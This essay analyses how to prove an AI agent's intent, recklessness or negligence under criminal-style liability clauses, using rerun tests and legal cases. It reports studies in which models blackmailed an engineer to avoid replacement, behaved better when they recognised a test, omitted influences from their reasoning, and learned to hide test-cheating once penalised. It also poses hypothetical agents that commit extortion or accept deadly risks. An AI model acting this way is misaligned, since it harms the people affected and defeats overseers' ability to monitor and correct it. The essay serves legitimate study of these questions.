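Because nobody can read a list of point values off a language model, Ward and colleagues offer a second definition that relies only on behaviour. Under this definition, an agent intended an outcome if it changes what it does when someone guarantees that outcome. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent always adapts in the best possible way and never changes its behaviour without a gain, conditions that real models only approximate.

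Their simplest demonstration used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They told it to make the user say "banana", and it replied to a question about breakfast with a riddle about a long yellow fruit. When the user's question already mentioned a banana, the riddles stopped. When the question mentioned an apple instead, GPT-4 kept steering towards the banana. In another version, they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first tried to make the user say "monkey", as a means to that end, and then moved on to "banana".

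Changing an agent's situation can also correct a false impression of its aim. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is normally at the far right of each level, so a trained agent that runs there seems to be aiming for the coin. When researchers put the coin in front of one such agent, it carried on to the end of the level. It had learned to reach the end, which an observer could not have discovered from ordinary games because the coin was there too.

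For a real incident, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Restore the agent's instructions, files and notes to a point shortly before the act, and run it many times without changes to see how often the act recurs.
2. Add one fact that guarantees an outcome, such as a message that $40,000 has arrived in the film's computing budget, and run it the same number of times.
3. Run it again with a similar message that guarantees nothing relevant, such as $40,000 arriving in the budget for cinema posters.
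4. Compare how often the act occurs in the three sets of runs.

The third step is included because an added sentence can change a model's behaviour for a reason other than the one being tested. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the added sentence named it, in which case it had no such intention. Or it may have understood all along but given more weight to avoiding harm once the word appeared. A control prompt that named the explosive without mentioning what the user knew would show whether the word alone produced the refusal, but not what GPT-4 had originally understood.

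The method can also be applied to encouragement. In *R v Chail* (2023), an English case that Krook discusses, a young man told his chatbot companion that he planned to kill the Queen, and it replied, "That's very wise." Krook thinks that a human who said this would probably have been guilty as an accessory. But an accessory must intend to encourage the crime, and a chatbot might call any plan wise. One could test this by rerunning the conversation with a harmless plan, such as learning the piano. If the chatbot praised that too, its replies were probably meant to agree with the user, whatever he proposed. That result would not end the inquiry, because a human flatterer might still be guilty if he realized that his praise would encourage a killing.

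Reruns are harder to interpret when the agent's behaviour does not change. The agent may not have opened the message about the new budget, or it may be too inflexible to abandon a plan it no longer needs. A developer should at least check that the agent read the message and could have acted on it. An outside lawyer should also ask who chose which facts to change, since a developer that wants an act to look accidental can keep trying new wordings until one leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged.

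### The blackmail experiment

The best-known test of something close to a listed crime is *Agentic Misalignment*, which the AI developer Anthropic published in June 2025. It grew out of a scenario in Anthropic's safety report on the Claude 4 models. According to that report, as quoted in Willison's *Agentic Misalignment*, researchers gave the model access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

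The later experiment extended this to 16 models from several developers. Each model had a mission at a fictional company, learned of an immediate threat to it, and had an opportunity to remove the threat through blackmail. All 16 resorted to blackmail at least sometimes, according to *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives*. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. By design, the scenarios left the models no other way to achieve their goals. Anthropic reports that the models preferred ethical options when these were available.

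Intent matters only if the conduct fits the offence. The blackmail easily fits intimidation, the Illinois version of extortion. New York treats extortion as a way of stealing property, and cancelling a model's replacement does not obviously give it property. The closer New York offence is coercion, which is not one of the four named crimes. In California, the argument would be about whether staying in operation is the kind of benefit the extortion statute covers.

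The evidence of intent is fairly good. The models' preference for ethical options suggests that blackmail was a means of preventing the replacement, since an agent that wanted to humiliate the engineer would have had no reason to try anything else first. Adding an email that said the company had already cancelled the replacement would test this directly. If the threats stopped, the models' aim was to prevent the replacement. If they continued, perhaps the models were reacting to the affair itself, for example by treating any secret in an inbox as something to use.

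The experiment also produced evidence about what the models believed. In one variation, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real or a test before it acted. It blackmailed the engineer in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it said it was a test. The first group matters more for extortion, because a person who wrongly believes his victim is real still intends to frighten him. As Ashton describes, the English law on attempts judges defendants on the facts as they believed them to be, so someone who plants a fake bomb, thinking it works, can still be guilty of attempted murder.

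But the comparison is not controlled, because the model produced its own description of the situation, and whatever led it to say "test" may also have made it more cautious. It would be better to vary the evidence that the company is real, for example by giving some runs a working website and others an obviously fake one.

Newer models behave differently in these scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it often remarked that a scenario looked like a test, and a model may act differently if it recognizes an evaluation. In a 2026 post about its search for similar failures, Anthropic warns against reading too much into such rates. The researchers were looking for interesting failures and often adjusted the details to suit the models they were working with, so a low rate for another model may mean only that they did not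 find the version that would make it fail.

Neither 96% nor zero is the right starting point for judging a real incident, because the rates show what a model tends to do in one artificial scenario and the clause concerns what a particular agent did in a real one. A high rate in tests makes an innocent explanation of a real threat less likely, as a man's record of sending threatening letters might, but a zero rate does little to excuse a model that has sent a threat.

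### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. In the blackmail experiment, some of this text contained a plan to make the threat and an assessment of its risks. Anthropic concluded that the harmful behaviour came from "deliberate strategic reasoning", not confusion. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a study of how such wording affects readers, reprints the passage. If a person had written the same plan in a diary, it would be strong evidence of intent.

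However, a model's written reasoning, like a diary, can be false or incomplete. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how often this reasoning leaves out a real cause of the model's answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. In cases where the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In the remaining cases, a reader of the reasoning would have thought that the model had worked out the answer by itself.

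Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence of its intent. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. At first, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat. When the researchers penalized it for writing this, it learned to leave it out and continued to cheat. Anyone relying on a model's reasoning should therefore find out whether the developer rewarded or penalized the model for what it wrote there.

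Both experiments are about omissions, so they give good reason to distrust a clean record but much less reason to distrust an incriminating one. If the film agent writes, "I'll take the money from the sister company and hope nobody checks before Monday", and then does so, it would be odd to think the sentence had nothing to do with the transfer. If it writes only "securing budget", the reader learns almost nothing about its intent.

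The developer should still test whether an incriminating sentence affected what the agent did. One way is to restore the agent to the point just after it wrote the sentence, delete the sentence or reverse its meaning, and let the agent continue. Suppose the film agent makes the transfer in 180 of 200 runs with the sentence and in 20 of 200 without it. The sentence then helped produce the act. If the figures are 180 and 178, the decision probably did not depend on that sentence, though the same plan may appear elsewhere in the agent's notes or in its internal processing. The test cannot rule out awareness of a danger, because a person can know about a danger without letting it influence him.

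### Looking inside the model

Ashton quotes a judge in an English murder trial who told the jury that they could not take the top off a man's head and look at his intent. He thinks algorithms have an advantage here because one can examine their workings. This is easiest when a system explicitly predicts the results of its actions, because its estimate of the risk of a crash, for example, is then a stored number. He acknowledges that some systems choose actions without making such predictions.

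Language models have no labelled component for aims, but researchers can look for patterns of internal activity associated with a concept, such as "this is a test" or "the other person will be afraid". A pattern alone is weak evidence of intent, because it may show only that the model has processed the concept, as it would when summarizing a news article about blackmail.

Suppressing a pattern and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes provides more useful evidence, and is another form of changing one fact and rerunning the agent. In an experiment described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), researchers suppressed patterns associated with recognizing a test, and the model misbehaved more often in some scenarios. This suggests that some of its good behaviour in tests depended on recognizing them, which supports the warning about low blackmail rates.

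A court would have practical difficulties with such evidence. Researchers choose the label for each pattern, and another team might choose a different one. Suppressing a pattern can also disturb other processing in the model. For most commercial models, only the developer has the access needed to run the experiment, and the developer is the party whose duties are in dispute. For now, internal evidence is best used to support or weaken a conclusion that already has some basis in the agent's behaviour.

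### Scoring how goal-directed a system is

The tests so far concern one act. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose to measure a whole system instead. Their Functional Intentionality Test gives it a score from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

- purpose, or behaviour organized around a stable objective
- foresight, or anticipation of later consequences
- volition, or starting actions that nobody asked for
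- temporal commitment, or keeping to a plan over time and despite interruptions
- coherence, or consistency between means and ends

The overall score is the average of the five scores, and it places the system at one of five levels, from level 0 (below 1.0) to level 4 (3.6 and above). Chiappetta and Mahari want human oversight to increase with the level. They suggest that developers could lower the level on purpose, for instance by giving an agent less memory.

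The measure's developers have not yet tested it on any real system, and they describe it as a proposal, not a validated benchmark. Their only example is an imaginary assistant that drafts commercial contracts, which they score at about 3.0, or level 3. They leave open whether different human raters would give the same scores, and they warn that a system might simulate one kind of behaviour during an evaluation and show another in use.

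Even a validated score would not prove that a system intended a particular result. A surgeon is highly purposeful and far-sighted, but that is no evidence that he meant to kill a patient who died during surgery. The average can also hide a low score on foresight, the dimension that matters most in criminal law. A system that scored 0 on foresight and 4 on every other dimension would average 3.2 and reach level 3, although it could not anticipate any of the harm it caused.

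The measure is more useful before release, when a developer writing a framework could use it to identify agents capable of carrying out a long fraud without help. In a particular incident, a low score might support a claim of malfunction, since a system that cannot keep to a plan for ten minutes is unlikely to have run a three-week extortion campaign.

### Prompting and role-play

Critics of the blackmail experiment objected that the researchers had more or less prompted the result. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, a newsletter post by thezvi, collects several of these exchanges. One commentator, Wyatt Walls, pointed to a test suggesting that the models' apparent self-preservation depended on a single line in their instructions, about their ability to continue pursuing their goals. He thought it fairly obvious what the line implied, but he also worried that one line could matter so much,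 because many real instructions will be badly written. thezvi adds that people will routinely give models instructions like these.

A goal can be an agent's reason for acting even if someone else supplied it, so the objection, which only explains where the goal came from, does not rule out intent. A hired killer with no quarrel with his victim still intends the death, even though he kills because a client told him to. Ward and colleagues likewise count GPT-4's attempts to get the user to say "banana" as intentional, although they gave it that goal. If deleting the line about goals stopped the blackmail, that would show that the line caused the model to pursue its survival. Testing whether the model used the threat in order to survive would require a different rerun, in which its survival was already guaranteed.

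Instructions matter more for other parts of the clause than for intent. If a manager tells an agent to blackmail a colleague, the agent's intent may be clear, but the manager's order may count as human oversight, in which case the clause would not apply. In the blackmail experiment, the instructions included a goal but did not mention blackmail. This is closer to the cases the clauses were written for, in which a person asks for something harmless and the agent chooses a criminal way to do it.

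A more serious objection is that the model may only have been role-playing. Language models learn from a great many stories, and an inbox containing an affair, a threatened shutdown and a convenient deadline reads like the start of one. An actor who shouts "your money or your life" on stage doesn't intend to rob anyone, because he knows he won't really take the other actor's money.

The results for Claude Opus 4 count against the simplest version of this explanation. If the model had been playing along with a story, we would expect it to blackmail more often in the runs where it said the situation was invented, but it did so much less often. A more complicated version is still possible, because the model might have been playing a character who believed everything was real.

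That version would be hard to rule out, but it may not help the developer much. Suppose an agent with access to a company's email account threatens a real accountant, reads her frightened reply, lowers its demand to a sum she can afford and gives her the number of an account it has just opened. A human who did this while thinking of himself as a character in a crime novel would still have intended to get her money. He would have a defence only if he believed that the accountant was fictional too. The developer could look for signs of that belief in the agent's notes, and test for it by giving the agent proof that the accountant exists and seeing whether it withdraws the threat.

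## Establishing recklessness

Most accidents raise the question of recklessness, which is whether the agent knew about the danger and took the risk anyway. Unlike an agent that threatens an accountant, the agent in these cases is not trying to get anything from the people it hurts, and the harm is too uncertain to count as a near-certain side effect.

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent manages a stadium on the evening of a concert. A crew has just rebuilt a temporary stand, and an engineer needs an hour to check the bolts. Waiting for her would cost the promoter $40,000 in overtime. The agent writes in its log that there is a 2% chance that the stand will give way and kill or seriously injure about eighty people. Nobody is supervising the agent. It cancels the check and opens the gates, and the stand collapses.

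Recklessness has four parts: a substantial risk, no adequate justification for taking it, awareness of the risk, and a decision to go ahead. The table shows what would prove each part in the stadium case.

| Part | Functional reading | Imagined-human reading | Objective reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial risk | Engineering evidence about the stand, and the probability the agent worked with | Engineering evidence, and the probability a stadium manager with the same log would have believed | Engineering evidence, as a reasonable manager would have understood it |
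| No adequate justification | The benefit the agent was pursuing was too small | The benefit the manager would have had in mind was too small | The benefit a reasonable manager would have expected was too small |
| Awareness | Log entries, reruns or internal patterns show that the danger figured in the agent's processing | A manager who saw what the agent saw, and did what it did, would have realized the danger | A reasonable manager would have noticed the danger |
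| Going ahead | The agent registered the risk, could have waited, and opened the gates | The manager realized the risk, could have waited, and opened the gates | The gates opened although a reasonable manager would have waited |

The readings differ most over awareness. The objective reading does not require awareness, which turns recklessness into gross negligence. Other areas of law do use an objective test. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) explains that under the main international convention on sales contracts, a party that breaks a contract pays only for losses that it foresaw or "ought to have" foreseen. But someone who ought to have foreseen a harm and never thought of it was not reckless.

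On every reading, the court or official decides whether the benefit justified the risk. If the agent's own values were the standard, an agent that gave no weight to injuries would never take an unjustified risk.

### Changing the probability and the benefit

The Model Penal Code does not say how likely a harm must be for the risk to be "substantial". *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) notes that reasonable people could disagree about whether the word means "more likely than not". If it did, a 2% risk would never qualify. The Colorado Supreme Court held in *People v. Hall* (2000), a case about a skier who hit and killed another man, that a risk can be substantial even if the harm is unlikely, and that courts should consider both the probability and the severity of the harm. Eighty deaths or serious injuries are severe enough for 2% to be substantial.

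A 2% chance of eighty casualties (people killed or seriously injured) is 1.6 expected casualties. If the check would have caught any fault, the agent refused to spend $40,000 to avoid them, or $25,000 per expected casualty.

| Chance of collapse in the log | Expected casualties | Cost of waiting per casualty avoided | Reckless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24 | about $1,700 | Yes |
| 2% | 1.6 | $25,000 | Yes |
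| 0.01% | 0.008 | $5 million | Doubtful |
| 0.0001% | 0.00008 | $500 million | No |

Criminal law doesn't put a monetary value on a casualty, and a jury might dislike seeing one. But few people would defend the choice at a 2% risk, and at one in a million the stand may be safer than the drive to the concert, so the real argument would be about risks between those two.

The benefit of taking a risk matters as much as the probability of harm. Suppose a crowd is pressing against the closed gates, and the agent estimates a 30% chance that the crush will kill or seriously injure twenty people. That is six expected casualties, so opening the stand is probably justified unless the agent could relieve the crush by opening a safer exit. The crush is a much weaker defense for the developer if the agent did not know about it and was only trying to save on overtime, because under the Model Penal Code,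 how far someone departed from proper conduct depends on his purpose and the circumstances known to him.

An instruction to start on time "whatever happens" would not justify the risk either. A human manager with the same order from the promoter could not use it to excuse a collapse he had thought fairly likely.

Small risks also add up. An agent that cancels the check at fifty concerts, with a 2% risk each time, has a 64% chance of causing at least one collapse. If it adopted cancelling the check as a policy, it is fairer to judge it by the total risk. If fifty separate copies each made one decision without knowing about the others, each was aware of only a 2% risk.

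The collapse may not fall under a current law even if recklessness is clearly established. New York's law would probably cover it, because recklessly injuring someone is assault there. In California, 2% is almost certainly too low for either implied-malice murder or assault. In Illinois, a reckless killing is only involuntary manslaughter, which is not on the list.

### Risks the agent considered and risks it could have named

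In another version of this case, there is no log entry. After the collapse, the developer restores the agent to its state at 5:59 p.m. and asks it what could go wrong if it opened the gates now. The agent names a collapse in 194 of 200 runs. This proves that the agent could have named the risk if someone had asked, but not that it thought of the risk on the night, because the question itself may have prompted the thought.

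If it did, the agent's knowledge on the night was only latent, like that of the doctor who once learned about a drug interaction but does not think of it when prescribing. Whether the agent should have thought of a collapse is a matter of negligence.

Requiring the agent's log to state the risk would be too strict. A jury can infer that a man who drives past a school at ninety miles an hour was aware of the danger because it was so obvious, even if he never said to himself, "I might kill a child." The same inference is reasonable for an agent when a warning was recent and specific. For example, a human manager who read "Bolts not checked, keep everyone off" just before opening the gates would have had the danger in mind, and it is reasonable to infer the same of an agent if that was the last message it received before opening them.

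An agent's other actions can also show that it considered the risk. It might have closed the snack bar underneath the stand, or written "checked" in its report to the promoter when it knew that nobody had checked. But precautions can help the developer too. Closing the snack bar shows that the agent saw the danger and that it took some care, which makes its departure from proper conduct smaller.

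An agent can be aware of a risk without being certain of the underlying fact. It is enough that the agent realized a bolt might be loose. Refusing to look therefore does not disprove awareness. If the agent leaves the engineer's preliminary report unopened because the report "might delay opening", it has shown that it suspected a problem.

The absence of any such sign is weaker evidence, because a model's written reasoning can omit things that influenced it.

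Recklessness also depends on when the agent became aware of the risk. If the agent opened the gates at 6:00 and first thought of a collapse at 6:05, it did not open them recklessly. But if it then left the crowd in the stand until the collapse at 6:40, it may have been reckless in failing to clear the stand. A human manager in charge of the gates would probably have had a legal duty to clear it.

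### Testing a stated probability

A precise probability in an agent's log may not reflect anything the agent relied on. It is worth testing whether the agent's probabilities are accurate and whether they affect what it does.

Probabilities are *calibrated* if events happen about as often as the forecaster says they will. If a calibrated agent estimates a 2% chance of an accident on each of a thousand occasions, there should be about twenty accidents. If there are 150, the agent is not calibrated, and its "2%" means about 15%. Calibration is hard to test for rare events, because even ten thousand occasions with a 0.01% risk should produce only about one accident. A developer would probably have to test the agent on more common events and hope that the results carry over.

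An agent that underestimates a risk because it is poorly calibrated is not aware of the true risk. A human manager who honestly believes that a stand has a 0.0001% chance of collapsing, when the real chance is 15%, is not consciously disregarding a 15% risk, though his mistake may be grossly negligent. Conversely, suppose an agent writes that a stand has a 30% chance of collapsing and goes ahead anyway, but the stand is sound and falls only because of a freak gust of wind. The agent was willing to take a 30% risk, but arguably there was no substantial risk for it to disregard.

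The agent's use of such numbers elsewhere is also relevant. If it writes "2% risk of serious injury" next to every decision, even trivial ones such as the choice of font for the tickets, it is probably repeating a formula. Similarly, a manager who stamped "may be dangerous" on every form would not have shown much awareness of any particular danger.

The developer can test whether the number affects the agent's decisions by changing the evidence about the stand and rerunning the evening. The figures here are invented.

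| Evidence about the stand | Probability the agent writes | Agent 1 opens the gates | Agent 2 opens the gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most bolts already checked | 0.01% | 196 of 200 runs | 196 of 200 runs |
| No bolts checked | 2% | 188 of 200 runs | 195 of 200 runs |
| Several bolts visibly loose | 30% | 11 of 200 runs | 194 of 200 runs |

Agent 1 usually waits when the danger is high, so the danger affects what it does. It still opened the gates at 2%, which suggests that it weighed the risk and accepted it, and this is good evidence of recklessness.

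Agent 2 is harder to judge. The probabilities it writes may have no connection with its decisions, or it may understand the danger and not care, which would be worse than anything Agent 1 did. One way to distinguish these explanations is to offer it a precaution that takes almost no effort, such as a sensor that can test the bolts in ten seconds. If Agent 2 uses the sensor much more often when it has written 30% than when it has written 0.01%, it registers the danger but is unwilling to take more burdensome precautions. If it never uses the sensor, either explanation could still be right.

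These reruns show how the agent tends to behave. They support an inference about the night of the concert, but the log of that night is still the most direct evidence of what the agent considered.

### How well people recognize recklessness

Someone still has to decide from this evidence what the agent, or a human in its place, was aware of. Criminal law assumes that ordinary jurors can do this for human defendants. Shen and colleagues tested this assumption in 2010 in several experiments with 1,326 Americans in total.

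They wrote thirty short stories, each in five versions, about a man named John who causes some harm. In one story, John drops wooden planks on a bike trail and two cyclists crash. In the reckless version, he is aware of a substantial risk that cyclists will hit the planks, but he leaves them there because he wants to get on with his carpentry. In the other versions, he is purposeful, knowing, negligent or blameless.

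In one experiment, 201 participants read thirty of these stories and picked which of five mental states fitted each, with the legal definitions in front of them. Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time. Participants were right 88% of the time when John was blameless and 78% when he acted on purpose, but only 50% when he acted knowingly, 48% when he was negligent and 40% when he was reckless.

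Another 196 participants, who had not seen the definitions, decided how much to punish John. Their average punishments for knowing and reckless conduct differed significantly in only six of the thirty stories, and in one of those six they punished the reckless John more. Giving other participants the definitions did not solve the problem. Practice at sorting the mental states did not solve it either, even for those who had sorted at least three quarters of the stories correctly.

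This matters most in Illinois, where knowing that death is strongly probable separates murder from a reckless killing. That distinction is close to the one the participants found most difficult.

However, the stories may have made the distinction harder to draw than it would be in the stadium case. In some of them, the reckless John realized the harm was "very likely" and the knowing John realized it was almost certain. Those descriptions are close together, whereas the 2% risk in the stadium case is far from certainty. The reckless John also often "decides to risk it", while the knowing John is merely aware of what will happen, which Shen and colleagues suggest may have made the reckless John seem worse. But the stories told participants what John was thinking, which no witness can do in a real trial. Nine professors of criminal law sorted the same stories with 84% accuracy, so a trained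 official might do better than a jury.

Later work suggests that the choice of questions also affects the answers. *Decoding Guilty Minds* (2018) noted that there was little research on how potential jurors attribute mental states under established legal rules. In *Contrasting Guilty Minds*, which reports five studies from 2017, mock jurors were less likely to say that someone had caused harm "knowingly" when they could choose "recklessly" instead. A state reporting form with only the question "Would a human have known?" might therefore get more "yes" answers than one that also offered recklessness as an option.

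The size of the harm can also influence how people judge a reckless act. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026), a review of research on moral judgment, describes experiments in which the same reckless act drew harsher blame and punishment when the harm was severe, partly because observers inferred from the severity that the person had been more careless. Crime-analogy clauses apply only to enormous harms, so almost everyone who judges a real incident under one will be exposed to this effect.

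### What people attribute to robots

The experiments with John concern humans. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) tested whether people treat an AI system differently. Its 513 participants read about "Jarvis", who manages potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or did not. In some versions many people fell ill, and in others heavy rain diluted the fertilizer and nobody did.

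Participants attributed similar levels of knowledge and desire to all three. They could have said that the robot only "knew" in quotation marks, or merely "had information", but they favoured these weaker descriptions no more for the robot than for the human. Many people are evidently comfortable saying that a robot knows something.

We can learn less about recklessness from this result. The story presents the pollution as a fact, not a probability, and Stuart and Kneer told participants whether Jarvis knew about it. Participants who then agreed that he knew were largely repeating what they had read. Someone applying a clause has to work out what an agent was aware of from a long and confusing log, and the experiment did not test that.

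A companion experiment in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* comes closer to the stadium case. Kneer and Stuart told 347 people that the robot was aware of a 20% risk of pollution and used the fertilizer anyway. They varied how capable the robot was. The simplest version had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health". A more advanced version had all of these concepts and could form hypotheses about what people were thinking. The most advanced also had something like emotions.

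Participants were much less willing to say that the simplest robot knew it was putting people's health at risk, although all three robots in the story were equally aware of the 20% probability. They also blamed it less. Adding emotions made no significant difference. Kneer and Stuart conclude that people require a robot to understand other minds before they will call it reckless. But the advanced robots also had the concepts of pollution and health, so the experiment cannot show whether those concepts or the understanding of other minds mattered. It may simply be that a robot with no concept of human health cannot know that it is endangering anyone's health.

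That idea is useful for real agents. If the stadium agent wrote "2%" but tests showed that it did not connect a collapse with injured people, the number would be poor evidence of awareness. Few current language models would fail such a test. Kneer and Stuart's measure of recklessness also covers only awareness of the risk, not whether a good harvest could justify a 20% chance of poisoning people.

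Neither experiment distinguished risks the robot had considered from risks it could have named if asked. In a preprint of the first experiment, Stuart and Kneer leave for later research whether people would blame an agent as much for a belief it merely holds as for one it has in mind at that moment. A jury's answer to that question could decide a case in which the log doesn't show whether the system considered the risk.

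In the first experiment, participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, although people usually blame humans more when the outcome is bad. When Jarvis knew about the pollution and people fell ill, participants were also less willing to say that the robot knew than that the human knew. Stuart and Kneer suggest that after real harm, people look for a human to hold responsible instead of the machine. The effect was small, and for blame it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047) in the version where the robot knew about the pollution, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

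If the effect is real, the wording of the clause could change the outcome. A juror who is asked what the stadium agent knew might play down its awareness to keep attention on the developer. A juror who is asked what a human manager would have known has less reason to do this, but may be swayed by the eighty casualties. An agency could limit that influence by having a reviewer who doesn't yet know that the stand fell read the log only up to 6:00 p.m. and record what a human manager would have known.

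## Choosing the standard of care for gross negligence

An agent that never registered a danger was not reckless, but it may still have been grossly negligent. Under current law, this distinction matters mainly in New York, where criminal negligence with a dangerous instrument can amount to assault.

Suppose a network of hospitals lets an agent set drug doses and send them straight to the infusion pumps, and nobody reviews its orders. Clinicians in the same hospitals used to make a harmful error in 50 of every 100,000 orders, and the agent makes only 10. One night, after an update to the records software, the weights of newborn babies appear in grams instead of kilograms. The agent reads a baby of 3,400 grams as a patient of 3,400 kilograms, an impossible weight for a person, and orders a dose for that weight. The pumps deliver as much as they can hold. By morning the agent has done this to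 120 babies, all of whom die or suffer serious injuries. Its logs contain no evidence that it noticed anything odd.

The agent made a mistake that no clinician would have made, but it is five times safer than the clinicians it replaced. Whether it was grossly negligent depends on whose care is the standard and whether its good record counts.

### What makes negligence gross

Section 15.05(4) of New York's Penal Law (New York State Senate, *Culpability; definitions of culpable mental states*, 2014) defines criminal negligence as failing to perceive a "substantial and unjustifiable risk". The failure must be a "gross deviation" from the care that a reasonable person would observe in the situation.

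New York's judges have added a requirement of serious blameworthiness to these words. In *People v Cabrera* (2008), a sober 17-year-old driving four other teenagers to a lake entered a downhill bend at 70 to 72 miles per hour, where a sign advised 40, and lost control. Three of his passengers died. A jury convicted him of criminally negligent homicide and of third-degree assault, with the car as the dangerous instrument. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, threw out both sets of convictions. It agreed that he had been negligent, but it required "some serious blameworthiness in the conduct that caused" the deaths and did not find it in a young driver who had badly misjudged a bend.

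The court distinguished between creating a risk and merely failing to perceive one. The driving cases it reviewed show roughly where the line falls.

| Case | What the driver did | Enough for criminal negligence? |
|---|---|---|
| *People v Boutin* (1990) | Drove at about the speed limit in rain and fog, and did not see a police car stopped in the lane ahead | No |
| *People v Perry* (1987) | Drove at about 80 mph in a 55 mph zone on a dark rural road | No |
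| *People v Cabrera* (2008) | Entered a bend marked 40 mph at 70 to 72 mph | No |
| *People v Haney* (1972) | Sped along a city street and went through a red light | Yes |
| *People v Ricardo B.* (1989) | Raced another car at 70 to 90 mph on a busy city street and went through a red light | Yes |
| *People v Paul V.S.* (1990) | Drove at 90 mph in a 55 mph zone, sped up when a passenger said to slow down, and passed a line of cars that police had stopped | Yes |

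Speed alone was not enough in any of these cases. The drivers in the lower half of the table had also ignored a signal, raced or defied a warning. In dissent, Judge Graffeo thought a jury could have put Cabrera in the same group, because he crossed the double yellow line before the bend and never braked, as a racing driver might to straighten out a curve. The majority saw no evidence of a stunt, so the judges disagreed mainly about what he had been doing rather than about the law. In *People v McGrantham* (2009), the New York Court of Appeals applied the *Cabrera* test to a driver who made a U-turn across three lanes, and again found too little moral blame for criminally negligent homicide.

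California has no separate requirement of this kind. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 581. Involuntary Manslaughter* (2025), the person must have acted in a way that created a high risk of death or great bodily injury, and a reasonable person would have known that it did. The conduct must differ so much from that of an ordinarily careful person that it amounts to "disregard for human life or indifference to the consequences", so "ordinary carelessness, inattention, or mistake in judgment" is not enough. A California jury might well have convicted Cabrera, since a reasonable person knows that taking a 40 mph bend at 70 can kill someone. The Judicial Council revised this instruction in a 2025 supplement, so readers who need the exact wording should check the latest version.

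In California, criminal negligence depends largely on foreseeability. Under *People v. Rodriguez* (1960), which a later appeal court quotes, an act is criminally negligent when a person of ordinary prudence would foresee that it would cause "a high degree of risk". The defendant had left her young children alone in the house, and one of them died in a fire. The court reversed her conviction because, although leaving them was careless, nothing suggested that a fire was likely.

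In California, "gross negligence", the term used in the open wording, means the same thing as criminal negligence. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 253. Union of Act and Intent* (2025) has a single definition for both, and in *People v. Kumar* (2019), the California Court of Appeal was confident that jurors had taken one to mean the other. Civil lawyers sometimes use "gross negligence" differently. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, defines it as "failure to use even slight care". The dosing agent might not meet that definition, because it had checked each baby's record for allergies, which is at least slight care. The criminal definition fits better, since the clause uses the term to describe a crime. Illinois's SB 3444 uses "negligence" without "gross", so it may require a smaller departure from ordinary care.

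### Whose care sets the standard

Negligence always involves comparing conduct with a standard of care. Lawyers call the person or system whose care sets that standard the comparator, and writers on AI liability have proposed several.

*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* favours the standard that courts already apply to nearly everybody, that of the ordinary reasonable person. A reasonable person is more careful than the average person, and would not text while driving even though the average driver occasionally does. The standard also makes no allowance for a defendant's weaknesses. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English case that the paper discusses, a man built a haystack at the edge of his land and ignored his neighbour's warnings that it might catch fire. When it did, he argued that he had acted on his own best judgment, but the court held him to the prudence of an ordinary man.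 By the same reasoning, a developer could not excuse its agent by proving that agents of that type are bad with units.

An ordinary person knows that a baby weighs less than an elephant, so this comparator is easy to apply to the 120 newborns. As with the pool chemicals, it is much less useful when only a specialist would know of the danger, for example that a newborn's kidneys clear a certain drug slowly.

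That suggests comparing the agent with a human professional who does the same job. Under Rhode Island's H 5224, a developer escapes strict liability if it proves that the model met "the standard of care applicable to humans who perform the same function". The bill has a second defence for a "capabilities failure", in which the model performs worse than its user intended or expected but does nothing that would be a tort or a crime for an adult of sound mind. A developer whose agent misses a tumour because the scan is too faint for any careful radiologist to read could rely on either defence.

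The care defence solves a problem that the rest of the bill creates. An untrained adult of sound mind would probably be negligent just for trying to inject a newborn, whereas a neonatal nurse would not. The defence lets the developer rely on the nurse's standard of care. It makes little sense for intentional wrongs such as theft, which have no standard of care.

Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, also puts the machine in the worker's place. He compares a crane operator who mistakes the drop-off point and drops a steel frame on a passer-by with an unmanned, computer-run crane that makes the same mistake. The law now treats the unmanned crane as a defective product, like a crane that tips over, but Abbott thinks it has more in common with the careless operator. If the computer is safer on average than a person, he would judge what it did as if a person had done it. The manufacturer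 of software that misses a lung cancer would then probably be liable if a physician should have found the cancer.

In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) objects that comparing an AI with reasonable people sets too low a bar, because AI can and should outperform them at many tasks. The objection is fair if the comparison is with a tired pharmacist at the end of a night shift. It is weaker if the imagined pharmacist has the agent's advantages: he never gets tired, and his software can check every weight in the hospital in under a second. Since the checks take him almost no time or effort, he has less excuse for skipping them than a real pharmacist with a queue at the counter.

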